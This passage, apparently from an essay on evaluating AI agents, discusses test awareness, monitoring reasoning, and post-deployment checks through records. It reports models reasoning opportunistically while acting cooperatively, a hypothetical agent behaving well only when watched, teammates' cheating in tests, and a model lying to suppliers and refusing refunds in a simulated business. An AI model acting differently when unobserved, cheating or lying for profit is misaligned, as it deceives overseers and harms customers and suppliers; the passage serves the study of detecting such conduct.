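Reading a model's reasoning can help researchers spot this problem, but it isn't fully reliable. When Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs that the models knew they were in a test, it flagged 9 of 2,666 samples of reasoning. However, some of those samples were only summaries, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions, reasoning and messages of 11 models in 24 games, and found cases where a model played cooperatively but its reasoning was opportunistic. A player may cooperate for several rounds to exploit a partner's trust later. On the river, an agent might likewise run Clean only while the farmer is watching, so the researcher should include days when the agent has reason to think that nobody will measure the water.

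A good result on one kind of harm is also weak evidence about another. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in Vaid's experiments that never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Yet in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the same model lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The two tests differ in many ways, but in the vending business dishonesty made money at the expense of people outside the company.

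Some checks have to continue after the agent starts work. A shopkeeper's records show how many refund requests the agent received and how many it paid, without any need to simulate customers. Records are less useful for checking prices, because they don't show what a competing seller would have charged. They show pollution in the river only if somebody measures the water, and a firm that saves money by polluting has little reason to take those measurements.
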